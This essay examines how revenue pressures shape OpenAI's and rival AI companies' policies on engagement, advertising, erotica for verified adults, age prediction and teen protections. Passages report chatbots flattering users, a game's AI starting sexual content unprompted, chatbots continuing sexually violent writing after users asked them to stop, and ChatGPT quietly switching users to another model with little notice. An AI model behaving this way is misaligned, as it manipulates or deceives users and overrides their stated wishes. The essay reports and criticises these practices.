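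In September 2026 OpenAI began testing agents sponsored by businesses, which may make it harder for users to tell answers from advertising. People used to getting impartial advice in a chat window may trust a seller's agent in the same window more than they should. OpenAI's March 2026 update on its advertising trial reported no effect on its measures of consumer trust and said that people rarely dismissed the ads, but it gave no figures. Steady trust is good only if the company still deserves it, and outsiders can't check whether it does. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, suggests independent audits for this reason.

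### Business customers and investors

Anthropic earned $16.29 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports that customers mostly pay according to how much they use its models. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* reports that most of the revenue comes from businesses, which pay by the token, a small unit of text. Anthropic also sells subscriptions to individuals.

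A business that pays by the token resembles the advertising user in the table, since each additional message earns the developer money. But the business also gets a bill, which gives it a reason to check whether the tool is worth the money. By September 2026, more than 11,900 of Anthropic's customers were each bringing in at least $100,000 a year, and someone at a firm that spends that much will probably check. The divorced man isn't billed for his evening's use, so he doesn't have that reason to check.

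The bill doesn't entirely remove the temptation, because a coding agent also uses more tokens when it writes more than the job needs or never tells a manager that the project is pointless. Business contracts also change whom the developer wants to please, because the employer pays, not the employee using the product. Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so it has much more reason to listen to them than to any single subscriber.

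Investors reward AI companies for the use of their products before that use makes money. OpenAI's revenue rose by about half in the third quarter of 2026, to $10 billion, but its operating loss was $10.9 billion. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a reprinted Wall Street Journal report, puts annualised revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November. That was no higher than two months earlier and nearly 20 per cent below the company's expectations. OpenAI has signed up for around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade and hopes to sell shares to the public in 2027.

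A company with those commitments can't rely only on revenue from its present customers. It has to persuade investors that more people will use its products and that more of them will pay. A new free user can be valuable to OpenAI even if the company loses money on every message she sends, because she adds to the growth it can show investors.

### Time spent and daily users

OpenAI denies that it wants to hold people's attention. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), the company said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people had done what they came for. It wrote, "Often, less time in the product is a sign it worked," and introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. OpenAI was more direct in its advertising principles of January 2026: "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT."

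Two months after the August statement, Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange". Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that he wrote that OpenAI was facing the greatest competitive pressure in its history and that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising the number of daily users by 5 per cent before the end of the year.

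Strictly speaking, this target doesn't contradict the denial. OpenAI also said in the August statement that it watched whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly. Someone who opens ChatGPT for thirty seconds every morning counts as a daily user seven times a week, compared with once for someone who talks to it for nine hours every Sunday.

But under a flat subscription, the company spends more when people use the product for longer, and earns more when they stay subscribed. So when OpenAI disowned time spent as a measure in August 2025, while ChatGPT carried no ads, it gave up the measure it had least reason to pursue and kept loyalty, which made it money. The promise of January 2026 is more significant, because OpenAI made it just before it began to earn money from conversations. If advertising grows as planned, keeping the promise could cost OpenAI a great deal, and we would learn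 much more about the company from evidence that it had done so than from the slogan. Lange would still be critical even then, because he thinks retention and satisfaction targets can also set a developer's interests against its users'.

When Turley's team began tracking use in early 2023, some colleagues wondered why it mattered whether people used the product. A daily-user count doesn't distinguish a useful habit, like checking the weather, from a harmful one, like smoking. That difference matters here because Turley set his target after complaining that a safer version wasn't connecting.

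It isn't clear from the memo what employees did to reach the target. Altman announced the erotica plan in the same month, but the reporting doesn't establish that one led to the other. Altman raised a second alarm in December 2025, when he declared a "code red". Becher reports that the effort included improving personalisation and getting ChatGPT to answer a wider range of questions. People who complain about over-refusal had been asking for the second change on grounds of respect, and they should welcome it even though OpenAI listed it as a way to fend off rivals.

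By December 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had told employees in a memo obtained by Bloomberg that discounted revenue would replace the number of users as the company's top priority. Discounted revenue counts money expected later at less than its face value. Employees were also to assess the effect on revenue before starting any project. The Taiwanese outlet United Daily News reported this in *OpenAI*.

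The order to think about revenue first is in tension with the January principles, in which OpenAI also said that it put user trust and user experience ahead of revenue. The order doesn't necessarily mean that revenue wins every conflict. Friar said around the same time that OpenAI would hold back a model it didn't think was ready. But an employee who wants to build a better bedtime lock for people like Ruth now has to explain how it will affect sales.

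### What heavy use does to people

OpenAI helped produce some of the best-known evidence on heavy use. In autumn 2024 its safety researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology analysed survey answers from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and recruited 981 people to use the chatbot daily for a month. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the people with the worst mental and social outcomes on average were those who used ChatGPT most. Their conversations were also more emotional and sometimes included pet names. The researchers had worried about the new humanlike voice and were surprised to find that it made no difference.

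The trial doesn't show that heavy use caused those outcomes, because the researchers didn't decide who would become a heavy user. Long sessions may have taken time away from sleep and friends. But lonely people may also turn to a chatbot more often, and someone who has just lost a job has more time to chat and more reason to be unhappy.

Heavy users of a chatbot can be much more likely to be lonely than light users even if the chatbot makes nobody lonelier. Imagine 1,000 people, of whom 200 are lonely before they start using it. Half of the lonely people become heavy users, as do a tenth of the other 800. That makes 180 heavy users, of whom 100, or 56 per cent, are lonely. Among the 820 light users, 100 are lonely, or 12 per cent. Heavy users are therefore more than four times as likely to be lonely.

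Evidence of causation has to come from experiments that change what people are given. Ibrahim and colleagues ran a three-week experiment, but it varied the chatbot's manner, not the amount of use, so it doesn't show the effect of an extra hour of use a day.

OpenAI could measure how its break reminders affect users more easily than anyone else could. When it introduced them, it could have shown them to a random half of the people with long sessions, then asked both halves a month later how they were sleeping and whether they had seen their friends. It already uses A/B tests to see which version of a model people come back to. A randomised trial of usage limits among people who say they want one would be better, because it would test a choice they had made for themselves.

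After GPT-5 came out, OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07 per cent of users, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15 per cent, or about 1.2 million, showed possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The estimates do not show how many of these cases ChatGPT caused. The MIT lab found that GPT-5 handled simulated mental health crises much better than its predecessor but still faltered when people spoke of feeling addicted to chatbots.

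OpenAI's incentives would be similar even if loneliness leads to heavy use and not the other way round. ChatGPT wouldn't be to blame for the loneliness, but its most frequent users would still include a disproportionate number of unhappy people, and OpenAI would profit from their return whether or not the conversations helped them.

A long session is not necessarily a sign of a problem. A programmer may send 100 messages before lunch, and a housebound woman may have good reasons to talk to ChatGPT all afternoon. A company that treated them both as patients would be paternalistic. In Europe, OpenAI may soon have to examine more closely whether long sessions harm users. Mint's *OpenAI’s ad business hits $1 billion within 200 days* reports that in August 2026 the European Union brought ChatGPT under the stricter rules of its Digital Services Act, which require the company to identify and reduce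 risks, including those to users' mental well-being.

### Does revenue predict permissiveness?

If companies adopt permissive policies to make money, those that profit from consumers' attention should be more permissive than those that sell to businesses. A few cases fit this prediction. In July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched an anime companion in lingerie, and Becher reports that xAI's companions will flirt and remove clothing when asked. *Two Months Ago, Sam Altman Was Boasting* (Tangermann, 2025) recounts an interview from the following month in which the interviewer suggested to Altman that such an avatar would get people to spend time. Altman replied, "Apparently, it does."

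Microsoft, by contrast, earns most of its money from software and cloud services for businesses. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of its AI division, said in October 2025 that the company would not provide erotic chatbots. Anthropic's usage policy also barred sexually explicit content that year, and Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, reports that Anthropic has no plan to sell advertising. OpenAI falls between these companies and xAI. In early 2026 about 60 per cent of its revenue came from consumers and 40 per cent from businesses, according to The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Touts Early Advertising Win After Buzzkill Cutbacks*. OpenAI announced plans for erotica, then put them on hold as it turned towards business customers.

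Pandorabots is an exception. Its chief executive, Lauren Kunze, says it has deliberately avoided sexualised chatbots because they appeal to young users and can encourage antisocial or dangerous behaviour. The company has a particularly strong commercial reason to allow them, since it offers more than 300,000 AI companions and Kunze estimates that about 30 per cent of all conversations with chatbots turn romantic or sexual. She has an interest in making her rivals look bad, but she is also turning down business.

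The motives of Character.AI, another companion service, are harder to judge. Tangermann describes its parental controls as comically easy for minors to bypass. Weak controls may mean that a company doesn't want to lose young users, or that it built the controls badly, but they are little evidence of what it thinks adults should be free to do.

Leaving Character.AI aside, that makes five companies, of which OpenAI, xAI and Pandorabots depend heavily on individual users. Only OpenAI and xAI, both in that group, have launched or announced sexual features. Two companies picked at random from the five would both come from the consumer group three times in ten. The pattern is therefore weak, and one more company in either group could erase it.

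Even a strong pattern would have more than one explanation. Founders who dislike the idea of selling companionship may choose business customers for that reason, in which case the policy explains the revenue. Business buyers may not want their supplier in the news for erotica. Many advertisers don't want their brands to appear near it, so advertising could make OpenAI stricter about sex while giving it more reason to want people chatting.

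Anthropic's refusal to carry ads shows how hard it is to infer a company's motive from its policy. The policy costs Anthropic little revenue, because most of its money comes from businesses, and it has been useful publicity. Anthropic made its criticism of OpenAI's advertising a central theme of its first Super Bowl campaign. The refusal may still be good for users, because Anthropic doesn't earn advertising money when they ask about products.

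Sexual content is the easiest kind of permissiveness to see, but flattery is another, and Cheng and colleagues found it in models from several companies. A company may ban erotica to reassure its business customers and still train a model that tells people what they want to hear, so comparing companies only by their adult content would miss this.

Comparing OpenAI's policies over time is cleaner than comparing five different companies. In 2020, its employees argued over Replika, a companion app that ran on OpenAI's technology and whose users often had sexual conversations with it. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, thought the arrangement was risky, while others argued that adults should be allowed to do what they wanted. The two companies stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its models for adult content. At that time, OpenAI had no consumer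 chatbot and no daily-user target. It had both four years later, when Altman announced that it would allow erotica for verified adults, but it also had better safeguards and hundreds of millions of users who could ask for erotica themselves.

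## The plan to allow erotica for verified adults

In September 2026, eleven months after Altman promised erotica to verified adults, ChatGPT still didn't offer it. OpenAI had postponed the feature and then put it on hold without a new date. The company had explicitly justified the feature as treating adults like adults, so its handling of the plan is good evidence of how much weight it gives that principle against competing considerations.

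### From the promise to the hold

OpenAI was considering sexual content long before Altman's post. Its Model Spec of May 2024 barred models from producing such material, but said the company was exploring whether it could responsibly offer it "in age-appropriate contexts". The National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE, 2024), an American group that campaigns against pornography, quoted the passage with dismay in a report on OpenAI. The idea therefore didn't begin as a response to weak sales in 2025, although they may explain the timing of the announcement. *Mark Cuban warns that OpenAI’s new plan to allow adults-only erotica* (Roytburg, 2025) cites Deutsche Bank research which found that spending on ChatGPT had "stalled".

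Altman announced the plan without telling his employees first, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation. Hours earlier, OpenAI had introduced a council of outside experts on wellbeing and AI. The company said it would ask the council how erotica might affect users, according to a New York Times passage quoted in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. This sequence was odd, since Altman had already told the public when the erotica would arrive.

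The plan was narrower than many people assumed. Altman said that users in a mental health crisis would get no new freedom, and OpenAI told Nolan that it would keep its rules against harmful uses such as deepfakes. The company later decided to allow explicit text but not explicit images, audio or video. A spokesperson called the result smut rather than pornography, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*.

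OpenAI did not launch the feature in December 2025 as planned. Becher reports that Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, gave early 2026 as the new date. In early March OpenAI postponed the launch again. A spokesperson told Axios that the company wanted to concentrate on work that mattered to more users, including the model's intelligence, its personality, personalisation and making ChatGPT "more proactive". "We still believe in the principle of treating adults like adults," he said in the statement quoted by Tom's Guide, but he added that getting the experience right would take more time.

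Later that month the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the feature indefinitely. The company wanted to do long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding whether to launch it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* (2026) adds that OpenAI cited a lack of hard data on how such chats affect people. In September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the project still had no launch date.

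OpenAI gave two reasons in one month, first that it had more important work and then that it didn't know enough about the effects. Both may be true. But if the company needed long-term research in March, it should not have promised the feature for December. Altman's claim in October that OpenAI had mitigated "the serious mental health issues" applied to ChatGPT as it then was and did not cover the effects of a chatbot that could also be a sexual partner.

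### The case for allowing it

The best argument for the plan is that adults can already read this material legally. Ordinary bookshops sell explicit novels, and nobody at the till asks whether the customer is lonely. A story that a chatbot writes for one adult in private harms other people no more than a paperback does. It also involves no performers, so it avoids the worry about coercion that hangs over filmed pornography. (People whose writing helped to train the model may have a grievance. 404 Media's *OpenAI Catches Up to AI Market Reality* points out that the training data includes the work of romance novelists and years of posts by sex workers. But that is a complaint about how OpenAI obtained its data, and it applies to the chatbot's sonnets too.)

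Authors have a particular reason to want the change. A romance novelist who uses ChatGPT to tighten her dialogue may find that it tones down her sex scenes. OpenAI's written rules made an exception for creative work, but a short request may not show whether it comes from a novelist. With an adult mode, neither she nor a reader who just wants a dirty story would have to prove a literary purpose, which is what treating them as adults should mean here.

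Sexual expression also matters to people who will never publish anything. Someone may want to explore a taste he is too embarrassed to mention to his wife, or find out in private whether he has it at all. A widow may miss sex but not want a new partner. Becher reports that some people see AI companions as a harmless way to comfort lonely users. No one knows whether they are harmless, but comfort is a real benefit, and some critics count only the risks.

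People would still want AI erotica if OpenAI refused to provide it. 404 Media reports that people already role-play erotic scenes with Claude, Gemini and Grok, whether or not the terms of use permit it. Others go to specialised services, which The Next Web describes as smaller and less closely watched. Nolan cites an estimate by the investment firm Ark Invest that adult AI platforms took 14.5 per cent of a market previously dominated by OnlyFans, up from 1.5 per cent a year earlier. OpenAI could plausibly look after these users better than a tiny company with no safety staff. This argument needs care, because a company could defend selling almost anything by saying that someone worse would sell it otherwise.

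Altman's comparison with R-rated films is a good defence of allowing explicit text, but a poor one of allowing an explicit companion. Society lets adults watch things it keeps from children, and it doesn't ask the adults to justify their taste. But a film is finished before anyone rates it, shows every viewer the same scenes and ends after about two hours. A chatbot writes each scene for one person, remembers what they liked last time and answers when they tell it they are in love. No ratings board could review that conversation in advance.

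### Immorality, minors and dependence

People who opposed the plan often treated three separate complaints as one: that erotica is bad, that children will get hold of it, and that an intimate chatbot makes people dependent. Each complaint calls for a different remedy, and answering one doesn't answer the others.

Altman's line about not being the "elected moral police" answers only the complaint that erotica is bad, which the most prominent critics mostly didn't make. The investor Mark Cuban wrote, "This is not about porn." Steven Adler, who led product safety at OpenAI in 2021, argued in the New York Times that erotica isn't "bad per se" (quoted in Tangermann, *Former OpenAI Insider Says It’s Failed Its Users*). NCOSE comes closest to a moral objection, since 404 Media reads its position as being that even adults shouldn't be allowed erotic role-play with chatbots. But NCOSE (2025) argued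 mainly on grounds of harm, calling sexual chatbots "inherently risky" and describing them as data-harvesting tools built to keep people engaged.

Anyone who does object that erotica degrades its reader has Mill to answer. Ruth is entitled to bad taste.

The complaint about minors is more serious. Cuban told Altman that the plan would "backfire. Hard", because no parent would trust the age check. At one point OpenAI's age software misclassified about 12 per cent of minors as adults. With roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, that would be about 12 million minors if the error were spread evenly. Worrying about this is not paternalistic towards adults, because Mill never meant his principle to cover children. The risk may justify delaying the launch. But the complaint would disappear if the age check worked perfectly, and it gives no reason to think that the feature would be bad for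 adults.

Cuban would still have reason to worry if erotica were banned. He feared that children would develop "relationships" with a chatbot that could lead them in very personal directions, and a lonely 14-year-old can form one without anything explicit being written. He also suspected that such chatbots might damage young adults, though he admitted in Quiroz-Gutierrez's article that nobody yet knows how addictive they are.

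Dependence is the complaint that bears directly on whether giving an adult what he asks for serves him well. He may enjoy every conversation and still find after a year that he has stopped seeing friends or can't face an evening without the chatbot. If he would have refused that outcome had he foreseen it, giving him what he wanted each night didn't serve his autonomy.

Adler's experience is the main evidence from inside OpenAI. In an essay condensed in DT Next's *Moral hazard*, he writes that in the spring of 2021 his team found that a customer's text adventure game, which ran on OpenAI's technology, kept turning into sexual fantasy. Some of it involved children or violent abduction. One analysis classed more than 30 per cent of players' conversations as explicitly lewd. OpenAI banned adult content later that year. Adler says his team didn't want to be the morality police either, but they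 were troubled by how intensely some users became attached to chatbots, and they thought volatile sexual exchanges were risky for people who were already struggling.

In that game the AI sometimes started the sexual content itself. NCOSE complains that other chatbots have pushed sexually violent writing on users who had asked them to stop. Respect for adults' choices can't justify either. A defensible adult mode would wait for the user to ask and stop as soon as the user said so.

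The evidence that sexual chatbots make people dependent is still thin. NCOSE cites research in which adults who used romantic or sexual AI, especially young men, reported more depression and lower satisfaction with life. Like the studies of heavy use, this research can't show which came first. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports a survey of 1,012 American adults in which nearly a third said they had had an intimate or romantic relationship with a chatbot. The survey came from a counselling business, and even if the number is right, it shows only that such relationships are common, and many of them may be pleasant and brief. A few terrible stories and a plausible mechanism can justify caution, but not a permanent ban.

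Erotica and intimacy can also be separated. After Altman's announcement, Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, wrote that people often conflate AI erotica with AI romantic relationships. She was more worried about the relationships, mostly because they could leave users "pretty vulnerable to the AI company". That seems right. If Ruth reads an explicit story about two invented people and closes the window, OpenAI gains no special power over her. But if she is in a romantic relationship with ChatGPT, the company can change its personality overnight, raise the price of access, or retire the model with 15 days' notice. Becher notes that OpenAI stores all ChatGPT conversations, including explicit ones, so the company would also have a record of what she told it.

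Users grew attached to GPT-4o while OpenAI's rules still forbade explicit erotica on request, so forbidding sex scenes is a weak protection against dependence.

In October, Altman announced that the new ChatGPT would allow erotica and behave "more like what people liked about 4o", in the words Roytburg quotes. OpenAI went ahead with the friendlier personality but held back the erotica. When it postponed the adult mode in March, it said it would work instead on personality, personalisation and making the chatbot more proactive. For people prone to dependence, a personalised chatbot that has a manner they love and acts before they ask is probably riskier than one that will write a sex scene on request. OpenAI has improved how its models respond to people in distress, which helps, but postponing the erotica does little to address concerns about emotional attachment.

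### Opposition inside the company

When OpenAI briefed its wellbeing council in January 2026, all eight members opposed the plan. They warned that erotica could make users unhealthily dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways to reach it. One of them, thinking of people who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with the chatbot, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The Decoder reports that by then the company had told the council it meant to go ahead.

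A company doesn't have to obey its advisers. Mental health experts hear often about the worst cases and rarely meet adults who enjoy erotica without trouble, so they may underrate what adults lose from a ban. But OpenAI had publicly said it would put this question to the council. If objections from all eight members weren't enough to change the plan, it is hard to see what the consultation was for, other than improving the details.

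Employees also feared that people would use the feature compulsively, drift towards increasingly extreme material, and let it crowd out real relationships. Some doubted that a company founded to benefit humanity should spend its engineers' time on this.

The plan also ran into technical problems. OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content, so its engineers first had to teach a model to write what it had been trained to refuse. The Next Web reports that when they used data that included sexual material, the model also produced scenes of incest and bestiality, which were difficult to filter out. The Decoder adds that OpenAI was struggling to permit erotica while reliably blocking non-consensual scenes and child sexual abuse material. Even someone who thinks that Ruth has every right to her story should accept these problems as a reason for delay.

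The reason OpenAI fired one of the plan's opponents is disputed. Ryan Beiermeister was OpenAI's vice president of product policy and spoke out against the adult mode, according to Thubron in *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier*. OpenAI fired her in early January 2026, after a leave of absence. The company told her it was for sex discrimination against a male colleague, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by The Currency. She called the allegation "absolutely false". OpenAI also said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised at work, Landymore reports in Futurism.

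Demand Progress, an American advocacy group, ran the story under a headline about companies dismissing safety warnings in pursuit of profit. It said OpenAI had fired her "after" she warned that the mode would harm users and that its safeguards against child exploitation weren't good enough. That order is correct, but it doesn't establish that her warnings led to the firing. Without the evidence behind the complaint, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI punished a critic or dismissed an executive for misconduct. Either way, her warnings have to be judged on their merits, and the council raised much the same concerns that month.

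Some investors asked why OpenAI would endanger its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside", two people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times. Critics had assumed the upside was large. In *Dating chatbot expert*, O'Brien (2025) reported one specialist's view that ChatGPT subscriptions weren't earning much and that erotic content would bring in "quick money". According to The Decoder, Altman himself suggested it would help growth and revenue.

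These views are compatible. If an adult mode had attracted a million new subscribers at $20 a month, it would have brought in $240 million a year, less than 2 per cent of the roughly $13 billion a year that OpenAI was earning in late 2025. Businesses provided about 40 per cent of its revenue in early 2026, and losing 5 per cent of that business revenue to a scandal would have cancelled the whole gain. The million subscribers are invented, but even with three million, a cautious investor might prefer to forgo the revenue.

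The investors also had a recent scandal in mind. Users had flooded X with images in which Grok undressed real people, some of them children, and Thubron reports that several places banned the chatbot as a result. The comparison was partly unfair, because OpenAI's text-only mode couldn't have produced such images. But a single bad transcript from an erotic chat would have badly hurt OpenAI in front of a jury. The company already faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to deaths, and it had just told investors that those suits were among the top risks to its business.

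### What the episode says about OpenAI's motives

The four tests set out earlier give mixed results here. OpenAI did badly on the test of whether a company keeps to the principle when doing so costs money. In early March it set the adult mode aside to prioritize other work, though it said it still believed in treating adults like adults. The hold came in the same week that it closed Sora, its video generator, as part of a turn towards business customers and away from what it called "side quests". Sora had nothing to do with adults' freedom, so if OpenAI dropped both products for the same reason, the principle seems to have given the adult mode little extra protection.

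By holding the feature back, OpenAI gave up growth that its chief executive expected. Users wanted the feature, and xAI was already offering something racier. A company that would do anything for engagement would have launched at least a basic version by Christmas. But as with the sex bot avatar, OpenAI was refusing adults something they wanted, so the decision is poor evidence that it respects their choices. It is better evidence that OpenAI cares about things besides this quarter's usage figures, including its reputation and its prospects with business customers.

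The test about choices that reduce use can't be applied properly to a feature that nobody has used. Altman's condition that people would get a humanlike companion "only if you want it" was a good start. A better design would also let users ask for explicit stories without a companion, keep those stories out of the chatbot's memory, or set a weekly limit that holds even when they want to break it. All of these would take little work to build compared with teaching a model to write good erotica.

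OpenAI did worst at giving users the information they needed to choose. Altman announced that the mental health problems were under control and asked adults to take his word for it. Adler replied, "Prove it". He welcomed the figures OpenAI then published on psychosis and suicidal thoughts among its users, but pointed out that without earlier rates for comparison, nobody could tell whether the problems had eased. He suggested that OpenAI publish regular reports, perhaps every quarter, as YouTube, Meta and Reddit already do on other safety matters. The Center for Humane Technology's *OpenAI’s plans for “erotica” proves why trust isn’t enough* went further and treated his essay as proof that voluntary promises are not enough.

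Adler's demand needs a standard of proof, because no company can prove that erotica will never hurt anyone, and bookshops don't have to. A fair one would require OpenAI to show that the rate of serious distress had fallen since the spring of 2025, and that it hadn't risen again among adults in a small trial of the new mode. OpenAI could have run such a trial with volunteers who knew the risks. That would have respected them far more than an announcement on X followed by silence, and it would have produced some of the data the company said in March that it lacked.

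OpenAI's treatment of similar subjects is roughly what we'd expect if its motives were mixed. Altman's other example of adult freedom, a short story that depicts a suicide, earns the company almost nothing, so it doesn't defend only profitable freedoms. But it held back erotica after the subject had brought bad press and unhappy investors. The two cases aren't fully comparable, because written erotica also posed a training problem that a sad short story doesn't.

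Ordinary business priorities were enough to make OpenAI suspend the principle, so the company does not seem to have been following it wherever it led. Nor does it seem to have been pursuing engagement above all else. It is harder to rule out that OpenAI stopped because it had come to take the danger to users seriously, which would fit its stated wish for research and the failures of the filters. But the timing counts against this explanation, because OpenAI pressed on after its advisers' unanimous warning in January and stopped only when investors were asking about the upside and management was cutting side projects.

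That leaves two possibilities. OpenAI may believe in treating adults like adults but rank that belief well below its business, or it may use the phrase when it is convenient. Either kind of company would have behaved in almost the same way between October 2025 and March 2026, but they might respond differently to the research. If the research showed that written erotica does most adults no harm, and the results arrived just before OpenAI sold shares to the public, a company that believed what Altman wrote would publish them and set a launch date, even if its bankers preferred that it didn't.

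## Deciding which users are treated as adults

OpenAI shelved the erotica plan but kept the software it had been building to tell adults from minors. That software now helps determine which version of ChatGPT a person gets, and it sometimes mistakes adults for minors or the reverse.

### How the sorting works

ChatGPT asks people their age when they register, and anyone who answers 13 to 17 goes into the teenage version. Because people can lie, OpenAI also uses software to estimate their ages, which it calls age prediction. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) described the rollout as being in its early stages in December 2025, and the rollout continued in January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the estimate is based on how long an account has existed, when its owner is usually active, how usage changes over time and what age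 the person gave. If the estimate is too uncertain, the person gets the more restricted version. OpenAI gave no error rates for these estimates.

OpenAI keeps revising its age estimates, so it can move someone who has used the adult version of ChatGPT for a year to the teenage one. According to OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, that person can return to the adult version by verifying their age through Persona, an outside company, which asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. Persona deletes these within seven days and gives OpenAI a date of birth or an age estimate, but not the images. OpenAI then stops predicting that person's age.

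TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that some paying adults were put in the teenage version and resented having to prove their age. "Great way to force people to upload selfies," one wrote. The article suggests that late-night use or questions about teenage subjects may have led the feature to classify them as teenagers. If so, a maths teacher who plans lessons at midnight could be misclassified too. Shops also ask for ID before selling whisky, but they don't guess a customer's age from her conversations.

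OpenAI doesn't show advertisements on accounts it believes belong to minors, so it loses money when it mistakes an adult on the free plan for a teenager. Keeping its promise to choose the teenage version in doubtful cases would therefore cost the company money.

### What a stricter threshold does

Suppose 900,000 adults and 100,000 minors use ChatGPT. The software estimates how likely each person is to be under 18, and OpenAI chooses how high that likelihood must be before it restricts someone.

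| Restrict anyone at least this likely to be a minor | Adults wrongly restricted | Minors wrongly admitted |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 9,000 (1%) | 40,000 (40%) |
| 50% | 36,000 (4%) | 12,000 (12%) |
| 5% | 135,000 (15%) | 3,000 (3%) |

This example is invented except for the 12 per cent figure. Keegan, in *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT's planned "adult mode" caused concern within OpenAI*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's software misclassified 12 per cent of minors as adults.

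Lowering the threshold from 80 to 50 per cent restricts 27,000 more adults and keeps out 28,000 more minors, or about one adult for each minor. Lowering it again to 5 per cent restricts 99,000 more adults and keeps out 9,000 more minors, or 11 adults for each minor. At that threshold, 58 per cent of the people in the teenage version are adults.

If two-thirds of those 135,000 adults verify their age, 45,000 remain restricted because they have no suitable ID, distrust Persona or don't want to make the effort. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the restriction covers. Asking 11 adults for a selfie is reasonable if it keeps one 13-year-old out of a sexual role-play, but hard to justify if the adult version only writes essays more readily.

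OpenAI's software can miss obvious signs of youth. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, tested several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Its testers posed as young adolescents and sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days on locker combinations, puberty and middle-school homework. According to its report, *ChatGPT for Teens*, ChatGPT never moved these accounts to the teenage version, even after testers said they were 13 and its replies acknowledged their age.

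A user who registers as 19 and then claims to be 13 has given OpenAI good reason to doubt their age, and OpenAI had promised to restrict users in that situation. The test covered only a few artificial accounts, so it can't give an error rate, but it shows that OpenAI doesn't always keep that promise.

### Switching models in sensitive conversations

OpenAI also sorts people by what they are talking about. In September 2025 it began testing a system that could send a message to a different model from the one the user had selected. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said this happened when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The system judged each message separately, and the switch was temporary. ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

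*Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, written by a user, dates users' discovery of the router to 27 September, the day before Turley's explanation. OpenAI had announced a few weeks earlier that it would redirect conversations in cases of "acute distress", but The Decoder reports that Turley's description covered much more than those cases.

In the forum thread *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, a subscriber complained that they couldn't keep a chat on GPT-4o despite paying for it. In another thread, *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)*, a user wrote that the phone app didn't show when the model had switched and the desktop version showed only a tiny icon. A third user, quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, called the menu for choosing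 a model "basically UI theater". The Decoder describes neurodivergent users who had relied on ChatGPT to organise their thoughts and found the changes disruptive.

Soft paternalism would allow a brief intervention when someone may not be choosing freely, so OpenAI has a good case for switching models when a user talks about killing himself tonight. It has a much weaker case when a widow wants to talk about her husband, because sadness doesn't make her incapable of choosing which model to talk to.

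OpenAI's poor notice to users about switching models is harder to defend than the switching itself. OpenAI might reasonably fear that a message such as "we changed models because you seem upset" would upset people more. But it could display the model's name beside every answer, whatever the subject, so users wouldn't have to know to ask.

### ChatGPT for Teens as an admission

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections and features for accounts it knows or believes belong to minors, not a separate app or model. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (OpenAI, 2026) promises study tools that guide pupils through a problem, break reminders, and stricter handling of subjects such as self-harm and eating disorders. ChatGPT should also not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. Parents who link their accounts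 can set Quiet Hours, when the app is unavailable, and receive alerts in some dangerous situations.

In an attack published the same day, Elgan argues that by October 2025 OpenAI had defined unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT, estimated how many users showed it and worked out how to reduce it, yet ten months later gave the safer configuration only to teenagers. He considers the appeal to adolescent development a pretext. In his view, adults could have the safer configuration too without losing any of ChatGPT's value as a source of information, but OpenAI would lose money, because people who can't work without a chatbot keep paying for it, people who overuse it see more advertisements, and people who love it don't switch to a rival.

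The obvious reply is that OpenAI's principle requires treating teenagers differently from adults. *Building towards age prediction* (2025) had already ranked teenagers' safety above their privacy and freedom. OpenAI later justified the special protections by citing research on how teenagers differ in impulse control, judging risk, resisting their peers and regulating emotion. Refusing to sell a product to children, as wine merchants do, isn't an admission that it harms adults.

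That reply works for some of the features Elgan wants removed, since an office worker who asks for a finished report usually needs the report rather than a lesson in writing one. It doesn't work for unprompted hints of affection. If OpenAI thinks such hints encourage dependence, a user being an adult is no reason to include them by default.

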